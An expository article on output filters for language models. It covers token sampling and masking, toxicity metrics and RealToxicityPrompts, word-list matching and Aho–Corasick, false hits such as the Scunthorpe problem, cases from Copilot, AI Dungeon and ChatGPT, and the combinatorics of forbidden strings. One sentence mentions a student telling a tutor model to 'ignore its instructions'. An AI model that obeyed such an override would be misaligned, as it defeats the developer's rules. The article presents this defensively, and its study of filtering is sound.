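# Filtering offensive content from language model outputs, and how the problem grows with output length

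## How a language model writes, and where a filter can act

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, much of it from the web, which contains obscenity, abuse and hatred, so the model can produce those too. Companies that offer such models to the public therefore usually add an output filter, which is any mechanism outside the model's training that stops, changes or replaces offensive output. Offensive content here means obscene, hateful, abusive or otherwise harmful text that the operator (whoever runs the model) does not want it to produce. Some filters are just lists of forbidden words, while others are second models that check the first model's output. A filter that works well on a one-line reply may do badly on a ten-page story, because a longer text has more places where offensive content can appear and more harmless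 text around any short offensive passage.

### Tokens, probabilities and sampling

A language model writes in tokens. A token can be "a word or piece of a word" (OpenAI Model Spec, 2025) or a punctuation mark. Every token comes from a fixed vocabulary of size V, which for most models is between about thirty thousand and a few hundred thousand. A common word is usually a single token, and a rare word is made of several.

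At each step the model takes the text so far, the prefix, and computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Given the prefix "The kettle is", a model might assign 0.45 to "empty", 0.30 to "broken", 0.01 to "darn" (a stand-in for a real obscenity) and the remaining 0.24 to everything else. The program then picks one token. Most systems sample, drawing at random in proportion to the probabilities, rather than always taking the most likely token, so "darn" comes up about one time in a hundred. The program adds the chosen token to the prefix and repeats the process. Because the draw is random, the same prompt can give different text each time, and one clean output is weak evidence that the next will be clean.

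Say that after "The kettle is darn" the model gives "slow" a probability of 0.5, and after that a full stop 0.8. Out of 1,000 runs, about ten go to "darn", five of those go on to "slow", and four of those stop there. The continuation "darn slow." thus has probability 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.004. For any continuation of n tokens x₁, x₂, …, xₙ the rule is the same:

P(x₁…xₙ | prefix) = P(x₁ | prefix) × P(x₂ | prefix, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | prefix, x₁…xₙ₋₁)

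Each factor is conditioned on all the tokens before it, so the product does not assume that tokens are independent. The product shrinks quickly with length, so any particular long text is extremely improbable. Offensive text can still be probable, because a great many continuations contain "darn" somewhere and their probabilities add up.

### Four places to act

A cooking app might be about to show a child the sentence "The kettle is darn slow." when the operator does not want "darn" in it.

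A filter can act before the model chooses the token. Masking lowers the probability of "darn" from 0.01 to zero, so the word cannot appear at that step, and divides the other probabilities by 0.99 so that they sum to one. The probability of "empty" rises from 0.45 to about 0.455. Steering raises or lowers probabilities without forbidding any token. If it cuts the weight of "darn" to a tenth, the model still has about a one in a thousand chance of choosing the word. Both methods need access to the model's probabilities, which a customer who receives only finished text often lacks. Both must also work from the prefix, before the model has written the rest of the sentence.

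A filter can next act while the text streams to the user. Chatbots usually display tokens as they arrive, and a streaming check runs a classifier (a model that reads text and returns a score or label for offensiveness) on the part written so far. The check could halt the response at "The kettle is darn". By then the child may have read the word, unless the operator holds back a few tokens, which adds delay. The classifier must also judge unfinished text, and a passage that looks abusive can turn out to be a quotation that is condemned later in the paragraph.

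Once the response is complete, a classifier can read all of it. *Purifying AI*, an IBM explainer by Jonker and Gomstyn, describes a common arrangement in which the classifier scores each sentence from 0 to 1 and the operator sets a threshold, such as 0.5. The system replaces text that scores above the threshold with a notice that it has removed harmful content. A more precise filter can hide only the offending words. Because the classifier needs the whole text, the user either has to wait for it or may see a response appear and then vanish.

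The system can discard the response and generate another instead of showing a notice. A second attempt from "The kettle is" will very probably avoid "darn". If a share r of outputs fail the check and each attempt is independent, the system needs 1/(1 − r) attempts on average, which is about 1.01 when r is 0.01 and 10 when r is 0.9. Regeneration doesn't help when the check misses an offensive response, because the system sends that response to the user.

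Developers also reduce offensive output by removing offensive text from the training data and by safety training, which rewards the model for acceptable answers. Both methods change the model itself rather than screening its output, so they are not output filters.

### What counts as offensive

"Darn" is an easy case because the word itself is the problem. This is generally true of profanity, so a list of words can find much of it. Sexual content is defined by its subject, and it can be explicit in clinical or flowery language. An insult is aimed at someone and needs no rude word. Hate is directed at people for attributes such as race, religion, disability or sexual orientation, and it too can use ordinary words. Jonker and Gomstyn give the example "Those people are horrible drivers", in which no single word would be on a filter's list. Harmful instructions are even less like profanity, since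 directions for making a poison can be written in polite language.

The boundaries between these kinds are partly conventional. Jonker and Gomstyn sort offensive text into hate speech, abusive language and profanity, and count insults and sexually explicit language as profanity. Two classifiers for "profanity" may therefore detect different things, and a classifier's good score on one kind of offensive text is poor evidence that it will do well on another.

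The setting matters as much as the kind of content. Swearing that suits a sailor in a novel is wrong for a children's tutor. OpenAI's Model Spec treats the avoidance of swearing as a guideline, its weakest level of instruction, which context can override implicitly. A user's request for a realistic pirate is enough to do so. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the October 2026 version with its predecessor and found that guidelines were still weak defaults.

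TechRadar's *ChatGPT has started dropping unexpected f-bombs* describes a casual chat about an anime series in which ChatGPT used the f-word, although the magazine's AI editor had written nothing stronger than phrases like "God damn". The editor guessed that the chatbot had matched the tone of the conversation. He liked the change but expected that others would not.

An operator can set stricter rules, and the Model Spec ranks a developer's instructions above a user's. If a developer sets up a mathematics tutor to give only hints, it should still do so when a student tells it to ignore its instructions. A developer's ban on swearing would hold in the same way. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) sets out separate principles for users aged 13 to 17. A filter outside the model often has less of this context than the model. A word list, for example, treats the pirate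 and the tutor alike unless the operator gives each its own list.

### Counting a filter's mistakes

Once an operator has decided what to forbid, a filter can fail by passing offensive text or by flagging acceptable text. In the invented example below, people labelled 1,000 outputs, 50 of them as offensive, and a filter then sorted the same outputs.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
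| Offensive | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Acceptable | 19 | 931 | 950 |

Recall is the share of offensive texts that the filter catches, 40/50 or 0.80. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable texts that it wrongly flags, 19/950 or 0.02. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are offensive, 40/59 or about 0.68. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only if both precision and recall are high. Here it is about 0.73.

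Precision and F1 depend on how common offensive text is, even if the filter stays the same. If only 5 outputs in 1,000 are offensive, a filter with the same recall and false positive rate catches 4 of them and wrongly flags about 20 others, so its precision drops to about 0.17. Such a low rate is realistic. *REALTOXICITYPROMPTS* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) cites an estimate that roughly 0.1% to 3% of what people post online is abusive or toxic. A test set that is half offensive can make a filter look far more precise than it will be in use.

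A filter can also make the writing worse, and researchers often check for this by measuring perplexity. For a text of n tokens, perplexity is the nth root of 1 divided by the product of the token probabilities. For "darn slow." that is the cube root of 1/0.004, or about 6.3, as if the model had chosen each token from about six equally likely ones. If filtered text has a much higher perplexity than unfiltered text, the filter has probably pushed the model into unnatural wording. The measure is rough, since dull and repetitive text also has very low perplexity.

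### Toxicity scores and the RealToxicityPrompts dataset

Measuring recall requires human labels, and nobody can label millions of outputs by hand. Researchers therefore often use a toxicity score from 0 to 1 assigned by an automatic classifier, usually the Perspective API. It defines a comment as toxic if it is so rude or unreasonable that others would probably leave the conversation. The usual threshold is 0.5. The classifier makes mistakes, and its definition of toxicity doesn't cover politely worded harmful instructions.

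Two further measures describe how a model behaves over repeated attempts. Both use k outputs for each prompt in a set. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest toxicity score among a prompt's k outputs, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one output scores 0.5 or more. If three outputs for one prompt score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, and three for another score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, the expected maximum toxicity is (0.7 + 0.3)/2 = 0.5. The toxicity probability is also 0.5, although only one of the six outputs scored 0.5 or more.

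Gehman and colleagues introduced both measures with RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset of about 100,000 prompts. They took English sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, scored them for toxicity, and selected 25,000 from each of four equal score bands, so toxic sentences are far more common in the dataset than on the web. They cut each sentence in half. The first half became the prompt, 11.7 tokens long on average, and the second half is the human writer's continuation. About 22,000 of the prompts are toxic and 77,000 are not. The scores of the two halves are almost unrelated, so the toxicity is usually in only one half, and a harmless prompt may well come from a toxic sentence.

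In the standard test, a model writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt. GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, had a toxicity probability of 0.88 on the toxic prompts and 0.48 on the non-toxic ones. For 327 of the prompts, every model in the study, with or without countermeasures, produced at least one output scoring 0.9. Most of these prompts were already toxic, but some were innocuous text containing an opening quotation mark or a phrase such as "full of".

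*Aya Model* (2024) used the same method in 14 languages, again with 25 outputs per non-toxic prompt, and found an average toxicity probability of 8% for two versions of a multilingual model. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024), a similar multilingual dataset, reports results ranging from 0.04 for one chat model in Chinese to 0.49 for a small model in English. Comparisons across languages are uncertain because the Perspective API may be stricter in one language than in another.

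Both measures rise with k, because an extra output can raise a prompt's maximum score but never lower it. If each output independently has a 2% chance of scoring 0.5 or more, the toxicity probability is 1 − 0.98ᵏ: 2% for one output, 18% for ten, 40% for 25 and 87% for a hundred. For GPT-2 with no prompt, the expected maximum rises from 0.44 over 25 outputs to 0.65 over 100. GPT-2's toxicity probability of 0.48 on non-toxic prompts means that about half the prompts produced at least one toxic output in 25, not that half the outputs were toxic. If all the prompts were equally risky, a rate of about 2.6% per output would be enough to produce that result. Because some prompts are riskier than others, the true average rate is higher, but it can't be calculated from this figure alone.

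Figures with different k (the number of outputs per prompt) are not directly comparable, though they are sometimes presented together. Gehman and colleagues also tested PPLM, a steering method that adjusts the model's internal state as it writes. PPLM took 14 seconds per output, compared with 0.2 for GPT-2, so they generated only ten outputs per prompt instead of 25. Its toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts was 0.17, almost two thirds below GPT-2's 0.48. With 25 outputs per prompt, PPLM's figure could have been anywhere from 0.17 to about 0.37, depending on how unevenly the risk was spread over the prompts. PPLM would still do better than plain GPT-2, but the margin might be much smaller.

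## Word lists and why they fail

The simplest output filter is a word list, a file of forbidden words and phrases that a program looks for in the text. Operators of chat rooms and email services were already using such lists in the 1990s. How well a list works depends on what counts as a match and how much offensive text contains a listed word.

### Four matching rules

Substring matching is the loosest common rule. It flags a text if a listed word appears anywhere in it, even inside a longer word. With "darn" on the list, it flags "darned", but also "darnel", a weed that grows among wheat. Whole-word matching requires a space, a punctuation mark or the edge of the text on both sides of the word, so it passes "darnel" but also misses "darned". Stemming strips common endings such as -s, -ed and -ing before comparing, which reduces both "darned" and "darning" to "darn".

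An operator can use a regular expression, a pattern written in a small formal language, to specify which forms of a word to match. In the pattern `\bdarn(ed|it)?\b`, each `\b` marks the edge of a word and the question mark makes the ending optional. The pattern matches "darn", "darned" and "darnit" and no other word. Programs usually convert the text to lower case first, so capitals make no difference.

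Suppose the operator of the cooking app objects to "darn" as an oath and to insults, but has nothing against mending socks. The four rules then sort seven sentences like this:

| Sentence | Offensive? | Substring | Whole word | Stem | Regular expression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The kettle is darn slow. | Yes | Flag | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| The darned kettle leaks. | Yes | Flag | Pass | Flag | Flag |
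| Darnit, it leaks again. | Yes | Flag | Pass | Pass | Flag |
| You're as much use as a cold kettle. | Yes | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Gran will darn the sock. | No | Flag | Flag | Flag | Flag |
| Gran is darning a sock. | No | Flag | Pass | Flag | Pass |
| Darnel grows in the wheat. | No | Flag | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Matching whole words catches one of the four offensive sentences, matching stems catches two, and matching substrings catches three. False hits also rise from one to two to three, which is all of the harmless sentences. Each looser rule here flags everything the stricter one flags and more, so loosening can never lower the false positive rate and tightening can never raise recall. At best, most of the extra matches will be offensive.

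The regular expression achieves the recall of the substring rule with the single false hit of the whole-word rule only because whoever wrote it had already seen the sentences. It would miss "daaarn" and "that darning kettle", and changing it to catch the second would make it flag Gran's darning again. A rule that looks only at the word can't separate "darn slow" from "darn the sock", since "darn" is spelled the same in both. The operator could exempt "darn" when "the sock" follows, but a person who has lost a sock may say "Darn the sock!" as an oath.

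### Finding every listed word in one pass

A real list can hold thousands of entries. With 10,000 entries and a text of 10,000 characters, trying every entry at every position takes 100 million comparisons. The standard remedy is the Aho–Corasick automaton, which Alfred Aho and Margaret Corasick published in 1975. It reads the text once, a character at a time, and finds every occurrence of every entry.

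An automaton is a set of states with rules for moving between them. For a list of three words, "darn", "drat" and "rats", the program first makes a state for every beginning of a listed word: d, da, dar, darn, dr, dra, drat, r, ra, rat and rats. A start state for "nothing matched yet" brings the total to twelve. If the automaton is in the state "da" and the next letter is r, it moves to "dar".

The program then gives each state except the start a fallback link, which it follows when the next letter doesn't fit. The link leads to the longest proper ending of the current state that is also the beginning of a listed word. The link from "drat" leads to "rat", because "drat" ends in "rat" and the listed word "rats" begins with "rat". The link from "darn" leads back to the start, because no listed word begins with "arn", "rn" or "n".

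On the text "drats", the automaton moves through "d", "dr" and "dra" to "drat" and reports a match. The next letter is "s", but there is no state "drats", so the automaton follows the link to "rat". From there, "s" leads to "rats", a second match. The automaton has found two overlapping words without rereading a letter. If "rat" were also on the list, the automaton would have to report it on reaching "drat", so the program also stores with each state any shorter list entries that end there.

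Each letter in the list creates at most one state, and words with a common beginning share states. A list with L letters therefore needs at most L + 1 states. The three-word list has twelve letters and needs twelve states, one fewer than the maximum, because "darn" and "drat" share their d. A list of 10,000 entries averaging eight letters needs at most 80,001 states, however long the text is.

The scan is also fast, taking at most 2n moves for a text of n characters, plus the time to report the matches. Each character read lengthens the current partial match by at most one letter, and each fallback shortens it by at least one, so there can be at most n fallbacks. The program needs to store only its current state between characters, so it can also scan a response while the model is still writing it.

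As described, the automaton applies the substring rule. A whole-word rule also checks the characters on either side of each match, and a stemming rule requires the program to stem the text first. None of this is difficult for long texts. Word lists fail because of their entries and matching rules, so faster searching does not fix them.

### False hits

In April 1996 the internet provider AOL prevented people in the English town of Scunthorpe from opening accounts because its profanity filter had found an obscene word inside the town's name. Programmers still call this kind of error the Scunthorpe problem. Filters that replace words instead of blocking them can also spoil the text. One that changed a rude three-letter word to "butt" turned "classic" into "clbuttic". In October 2026 the games publisher Chaosium gave automatic content filters as a main reason for renaming a fictional god whose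 old name contains the letters of a slur.

Whole-word matching prevents most errors of this sort, and an operator can add exceptions for the rest, but only for those somebody has noticed. In 2008 a filter on the free wireless service of Whakatāne, New Zealand, blocked searches for the town's name because it matched words by sound and the first syllable sounded obscene. The town then added its name to the list of exceptions.

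Words with an innocent sense are harder to filter, because a filter can match the word correctly and still block a harmless use. *HALTT* (2026) collects 19 hate terms that also have neutral meanings. "Snowflake", for example, can mean a crystal of snow, a European plant with white flowers, or, as an insult, a person who believes they are special. Of the 18 terms counted, 15 appeared more often in a corpus of texts from 1770 to 1964 than in a corpus of modern extremist writing. These are raw counts, so they depend partly on the sizes of the two corpora. They still show that a model writing a historical novel or a weather report may need words that a hate list might contain.

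Medicine, law and teaching raise the same difficulty. A health lesson has to name parts of the body, and a reply that tells a pupil not to write "darn" in an essay must contain "darn". *EGS* (2026), which describes a safety system for educational models, gives an unusually open account of how its keyword list was built. The developers scored candidate keywords for risk and tried keeping the top 1%, 5%, 10% and 20%. The top 5% gave the best F1, and longer lists scored lower. Experts then cut noisy entries and added missing ones, which left 350. They marked some high-scoring phrases for removal or a lower weight, including "commit crimes", "hate speech" and "having sex", because pupils ask legitimate questions such as how free speech differs from hate speech.

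Some groups have also reclaimed slurs used against them, and say them among themselves with pride or affection. Twitch, a live-streaming site, permits such uses in its guidelines when the intent is clear. Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, tested whether AutoMod, the site's automatic chat filter, follows that policy. They picked 20 sensitive phrases, had GPT-4o write inoffensive sentences around them, often educational or empowering ones, and sent the sentences through the filter. AutoMod flagged 89.5% at a middle setting and 98.5% at the strictest. The test concentrates on the acceptable sentences that are hardest to judge correctly, so these figures are a poor guide to ordinary chat. AutoMod uses machine learning, apparently with a blocklist applied first, but on these sentences it behaved much as a word list would.

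### Misses

A list also misses forms that nobody entered. English has inflections, compounds and variant spellings ("durn" for "darn"), and new slang appears before anyone can list it. Adding words from other languages catches some of the missed terms but also creates false matches. "Mist" is a mild oath in German, so a list that includes it will flag English weather forecasts that mention mist, unless the program first identifies the language.

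Adding words to the list cannot help with insults, threats and hate expressed in ordinary words. "I know where you live" may be a threat or the start of an offer to drop something off. Researchers call hate in ordinary words "implicit". *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of commercial moderation services, quotes a plainly racist sentence that ties people's worth to the amount of melanin in their skin without using a slur or naming a race.

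How common such text is depends heavily on the dataset. In *ToxiGen*, Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) compared eleven datasets and found that the share of statements without profanity or slurs ranged from 26% to 99%. These percentages include harmless statements, so they don't measure how much hate a word list would miss. But the highest figure, 99.4%, comes from a set of 2,934 Reddit comments that were all labeled as hate. It is that high partly because the researchers who collected the comments were looking for subtle slights. Other datasets contain more profanity and slurs because their makers found the posts by searching for keywords.

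The lowest figure comes from a set of 80,000 tweets, of which about 74% contain profanity or slurs but only 7.5% are labeled as hate. So at least 66% of the tweets contain such words without being labeled as hate. Some of those may be offensive in other ways, but swearing was clearly a poor sign of hatred.

ToxiGen contains about 274,000 statements about 13 minority groups, half toxic and half benign, which GPT-3 wrote from example sentences. Depending on the group, between 94% and 99.8% of the toxic statements contain no profanity or slur. Human annotators still applied the label "hate speech" to 94.5% of the toxic examples they saw. Hartvigsen and colleagues set out to produce implicit hate, so the dataset can't show how often models write it unprompted, only that a language model can write it in bulk and that a word list would miss almost all of it.

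In December 2024 and January 2025, Shukla and colleagues set AutoMod to its strictest level and sent it messages from four hate-speech datasets, including ToxiGen. It flagged 22% of the hateful messages and 16% of the acceptable ones. On the two datasets of implicit hate, it flagged only 6% and 7%. Of the hateful messages it missed, 89.8% contained no profanity.

They then took 110 offensive messages that AutoMod had passed, checked that none contained a slur, and replaced the ordinary name of the group in each with a slur for the same group. AutoMod caught all 110. The messages were already hateful, so the slur alone accounted for the difference. The messages came from datasets of short posts, not from a chatbot's replies, but a filter that depends on slurs would have the same weakness on either.

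### A word list on GPT-2's output

In 2020, Gehman and colleagues tested a word list on a model's output as one of several countermeasures in their RealToxicityPrompts study. They kept GPT-2 from completing any word on the public List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words. The table gives the toxicity probability for each method, over 25 outputs per prompt except in the last row.

| Method | No prompt | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
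|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-2 | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| Word list | 0.27 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| Training with "toxic" and "non-toxic" labels | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| Raising the probability of non-toxic tokens | 0.31 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 0.09 | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| PPLM (10 outputs per prompt) | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.17 |

The word list helped a little everywhere. On non-toxic prompts, it did about as well as training with labels and much worse than further training on non-toxic text. Assuming all those prompts were equally risky, the share of single outputs that were toxic fell only from about 2.6% to 2.2%, so roughly six in seven toxic outputs remained.

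Gehman and colleagues warn that the Perspective API, which did the scoring, relies too much on swearwords and other obvious cues. A method that removes swearwords should do especially well on such a test, but this one barely changed the score. GPT-2 is old and lacked the safety training that current models have had, so the exact rates don't apply to modern chatbots. The reason for the failure still applies, because a model that can't write one rude word can still write something rude using other words.

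### What the same list removed from C4

The same public list produced false hits on a very large scale when it was used to filter C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus. C4 is a collection of English web pages that developers have used to train language models such as T5. Its creators took a snapshot of the web from April 2019 and discarded, among other things, every page that contained any word on the list. The list was originally written to keep a search engine from suggesting rude completions, and it includes words as ordinary as "sex".

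Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, built the corpus with and without the word list. Without the list, it held 395 million documents and 198 billion tokens. With the list, it held 365 million documents and 156 billion tokens. The list removed about 8% of the documents but 21% of the text, because the removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens, against about 430 for those that stayed. Part of this gap may be due to the kinds of page involved. But a rule that rejects a whole document for a single word is more likely to reject a long document simply because it has more words, and the same would be true of a chatbot's long answer.

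Dodge and colleagues then sorted a random sample of 100,000 removed documents into 50 clusters by subject. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine and health, or with law and politics. The filter was more likely to remove documents that mentioned sexual orientation than those that mentioned race or ethnicity. The researchers read a sample of 50 removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", and found that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were inoffensive or not sexual. Several of these discussed same-sex marriage or relationships.

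The losses also fell unevenly across dialects. Dodge and colleagues used a statistical model to assign each document to the variety of English it most resembled. The list had removed 42% of the documents classed as African American English and 32% of those classed as Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% for white-aligned English and 7.2% for the remaining category. The model was trained on tweets, not web pages, so individual assignments are rough, and it can't identify who wrote a page. Still, noise is unlikely to explain a gap this large. One cause Dodge and colleagues point to is that the list contains reclaimed slurs, including one that people find less offensive when a Black speaker uses it.

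C4's list filtered training data, and an output filter would process a different mix of text. Dodge and colleagues recommend against using such lists to build datasets from the web. The case against using them on output is somewhat weaker, since an operator can see and correct a blocked reply, whereas a model never learns from a page its developers discarded. But a user who writes in the affected dialect or asks about same-sex marriage would still trigger the same false matches. Classifiers have a related bias.

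### Lists on commercial systems

GitHub launched Copilot, an assistant that suggests program code, in 2021. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist at New York University, discovered that it checked both what programmers typed and what the model wrote against a list of 1,170 forbidden words. Copilot stored the list as hashes, numbers that a formula computes from each word, so people couldn't read the words directly but could hash a guess and see whether the number was there. According to NYU's *Banned*, the list contained slurs and other offensive terms but also "Israel", "Palestine", "communist", "liberal" and "socialist". Programmers later complained in a GitHub discussion, *Copilot stops working on gender related subjects*, that the assistant stopped making suggestions around the word "gender". One worked in fashion, where databases routinely include fields for age and gender. The programmers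 blamed a list of banned words, although another mechanism may have been the cause.

In spring 2021, OpenAI found that some players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on its models, were causing the game to generate sexual stories about children. It told the developer, Latitude, to act at once. In AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, Latitude says it had to choose between writing its own filter in a very short time and adopting OpenAI's, which would also have blocked the fantasy violence normal in adventure games. Latitude wrote a simple filter and admits that it did so badly.

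Players complained that they couldn't mention an "8-year-old laptop", according to a May 2021 WIRED report preserved in the AI Incident Database. Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community in Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* describes a flagged story about a ballerina with a twisted ankle, and another in which a mother could not hug her children goodbye. Latitude's Walton acknowledged that these were errors. The company had to block a combination of two subjects that are each common and harmless alone, which is very hard to do with keywords. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2021) reports that in August 2021 Latitude and OpenAI agreed on a new approach that would reduce false flags and no longer lock players out when their input triggered OpenAI's filter.

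In late 2024 people noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error whenever it was about to write "David Mayer". Five other names had the same effect. Ars Technica traced the behaviour to a hard-coded filter between the model and the user. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) pointed out that OpenAI's API was unaffected, so the filter was in the ChatGPT app, not the model.

Several of the names belonged to people about whom ChatGPT had invented damaging stories. Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue in 2023 after the chatbot falsely stated that he had gone to prison for bribery. TechSpot reports that OpenAI responded by filtering his name. By early December "David Mayer" worked again, but Cuthbertson (2024), in *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things*, found that OpenAI would not explain why the other names were still blocked. The filter on Hood's name blocked the false story,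 but it also blocked every true statement that named him and every mention of anyone else with the same name. A single footnote containing the name could cut off a long answer partway through.

The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025, specifies a keyword library of at least 10,000 entries, updated at least weekly. The library must cover 17 kinds of risk. Eight of these, ranging from obscenity to inciting the subversion of state power, need at least 200 keywords each, and the other nine, all kinds of discrimination, need at least 100 each. These minimums account for 2,500 entries, and the provider can choose how to distribute the other 7,500.

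The requirement is not very firm, because the document is a recommended national standard and the 10,000 figure appears in an appendix on assessing services that is marked "for reference". An earlier text, translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), had a section on the keyword library in its main body. The main body of the present standard does call for providers to review output with keyword libraries or similar technology when their models run on a user's own device. This makes sense for a phone, which has little computing power to spare for a second model. Elsewhere the standard mentions keywords alongside classifiers and human checks, so it doesn't treat a list as sufficient.

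### Where a list is the right tool

A word list takes very little computation and always gives the same result for the same text. People can also inspect it. Dodge and colleagues could rebuild C4 without the list because the list was public, and Dolan-Gavitt could find the political words in Copilot's list even though GitHub had disguised them. An operator can remove an entry by deleting a line. If a classifier had learned to flag "liberal", discovering that would have taken many test sentences and some statistics, and correcting it would have meant retraining.

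Word lists work best when an operator can write down every form to be blocked and the word itself is the problem. Slurs, apart from reclaimed and quoted uses, come close to this, and so do specified names. In these cases a list can guarantee, as a classifier cannot, that no form covered by its matching rule reaches the reader. An operator of a children's app who must keep out a dozen particular words has good reason to use a list, even alongside a better filter.

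False hits may also matter less for generated text than for people's messages. The programmer Darius Kazemi wrote a word filter for Twitter bots that rejects any text containing an entry, even as a substring, and so rejects "homology" and "Scunthorpe". He chose to accept such errors because a bot that loses one line can immediately produce another. This approach works well for tweets but poorly for a ten-page story, where one innocent match would discard all ten pages and the next attempt might well contain another. Hiding the word or rewriting the sentence around it takes less work than regenerating a long text.

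## How the number of offensive continuations grows with length

Each extra token multiplies the number of possible continuations of a prefix such as "The kettle is" by the size of the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are Vⁿ continuations of n tokens. For V = 100,000 and n = 100, about the length of a paragraph, that is 10⁵⁰⁰ continuations.

The vocabulary size of 100,000 tokens is a round number. *Selective Disclosure Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2026) lists vocabularies ranging from 32,000 tokens for Meta's Llama 2 to 201,088 for OpenAI's gpt-oss, and *DynaSpec* (2025) gives 262,000 for Google's Gemma 3. The number of offensive continuations depends on what makes a text offensive. If the operator just forbids certain tokens or words, the offending texts can be counted exactly.

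### Texts that contain a forbidden token

Suppose an operator forbids k of the V tokens and treats any text that contains one of them as offensive. Each of the n positions in a clean text can hold any of the V − k permitted tokens, so there are (V − k)ⁿ clean texts. The other Vⁿ − (V − k)ⁿ texts of that length are offensive.

A vocabulary of just "the", "kettle" and "darn" gives 3² = 9 two-token texts. Four of them avoid "darn", and the other five are "darn the", "darn kettle", "the darn", "kettle darn" and "darn darn".

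Dividing by Vⁿ gives the share of texts that contain a forbidden token, 1 − (1 − k/V)ⁿ. For 100 forbidden tokens in a vocabulary of 100,000, the figures are:

| Tokens | All texts | Clean texts | Share with a forbidden token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 9.8 × 10⁹⁹ | 2% |
| 100 | 10⁵⁰⁰ | 9.0 × 10⁴⁹⁹ | 10% |
| 1,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ | 3.7 × 10⁴⁹⁹⁹ | 63% |
| 10,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 4.5 × 10⁴⁹⁹⁹⁵ | 99.995% |

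As texts get longer, the number of clean texts grows, but their share shrinks towards zero. Each extra token multiplies the number of clean texts by 99,900 and the number of all texts by 100,000, so the clean share is multiplied by 0.999. The drop is hardly noticeable over a sentence, but the share halves every 693 tokens. It never recovers, because a text that already contains "darn" will still contain it however it continues.

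For a given length, the share depends only on the ratio k/V. With 100 forbidden tokens and texts of 100 tokens, it would be 27% for Llama 2's vocabulary and 5% for gpt-oss's. The real difference would probably be smaller, because a larger vocabulary can also contain more offensive tokens.

Nearly all of these texts are gibberish, since the count includes every possible sequence of tokens, but the number of readable texts grows in the same way. For example, if we build ten-sentence texts from 1,000 harmless sentences and one offensive one, allowing repeats, then 1,001¹⁰ − 1,000¹⁰ of them, or about 10²⁸, contain the offensive sentence.

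### Words spelled from letters

Many words span more than one token, and a model can often spell the same word with different token sequences. Counting continuations as strings of letters avoids this complication but adds another, because a forbidden word then takes up several positions in the string and two occurrences can overlap.

Suppose a filter forbids "DARN" in strings of capital letters (A to Z) without spaces. In a six-letter string, DARN can start at the first, second or third position, and the other two letters can be anything. That gives 3 × 26² = 2,028 offending strings, each counted once. For eight letters, the same method gives 5 × 26⁴ = 2,284,880, which is one too many because it counts DARNDARN twice. This overcount grows as strings get longer.

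Ian Goulden and David Jackson published a general solution, the cluster method, in 1979. Noonan and Zeilberger give the most accessible account in *The Goulden-Jackson Cluster Method*, which poses the problem as counting the strings that avoid a list of "dirty words". Their motivating example is a New York hotel whose neon sign sometimes lost its first two letters, leaving an embarrassing name.

The method considers every way to mark some, all or none of the forbidden words in a string. Noonan and Zeilberger suggest thinking of the marked words as the ones a censor happened to notice. A marked string has weight +1 if the number of marks is even and −1 if it is odd. DARNDARN has four markings: none (+1), the first word only (−1), the second only (−1) and both (+1). These weights add up to zero. In general, the weights for a string with r ≥ 1 occurrences of forbidden words add up to (1 − 1)ʳ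 = 0. A clean string has only the empty marking, with weight +1. Adding up the weights of all marked strings of a given length therefore gives the number of clean strings of that length.

This looks like more work than before, but marked strings are easy to build. Each one breaks up in exactly one way into single unmarked letters and clusters, where a cluster is either one marked word or a chain of marked words in which each overlaps the next. To keep track of length, write the numbers of clean strings as the coefficients of a series, called a generating function:

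f(x) = a(0) + a(1)x + a(2)x² + a(3)x³ + …

Here a(n) is the number of clean strings of n letters. A marked string is either empty, or a shorter marked string followed by one of 26 letters, or a shorter marked string followed by a cluster. If C(x) stands for the total weight of all clusters, then f = 1 + 26x·f + C(x)·f, and so

f(x) = 1/(1 − 26x − C(x)).

No ending of DARN is also a beginning of DARN, so two copies can never overlap. The only cluster is DARN itself, with four letters and one mark, and C(x) = −x⁴. The generating function is 1/(1 − 26x + x⁴). Multiplying both sides by the denominator and comparing the coefficients of xⁿ gives a recurrence, a rule that computes each number from earlier ones:

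a(n) = 26a(n − 1) − a(n − 4)

The recurrence starts from a(0) = 1, with a(n) = 0 for negative n. It can also be explained directly. Adding any of the 26 letters to the end of a clean string of n − 1 letters gives 26a(n − 1) strings, and the only bad ones are those that now end in DARN. Each of these is a clean string of n − 4 letters followed by DARN, so there are a(n − 4) of them to subtract.

For n = 4, the recurrence gives 26 × 17,576 − 1 = 456,975 clean strings out of 456,976, all except DARN. DARN appears in 52 five-letter strings, since any of the 26 letters can come before or after it, and in 2,028 six-letter strings.

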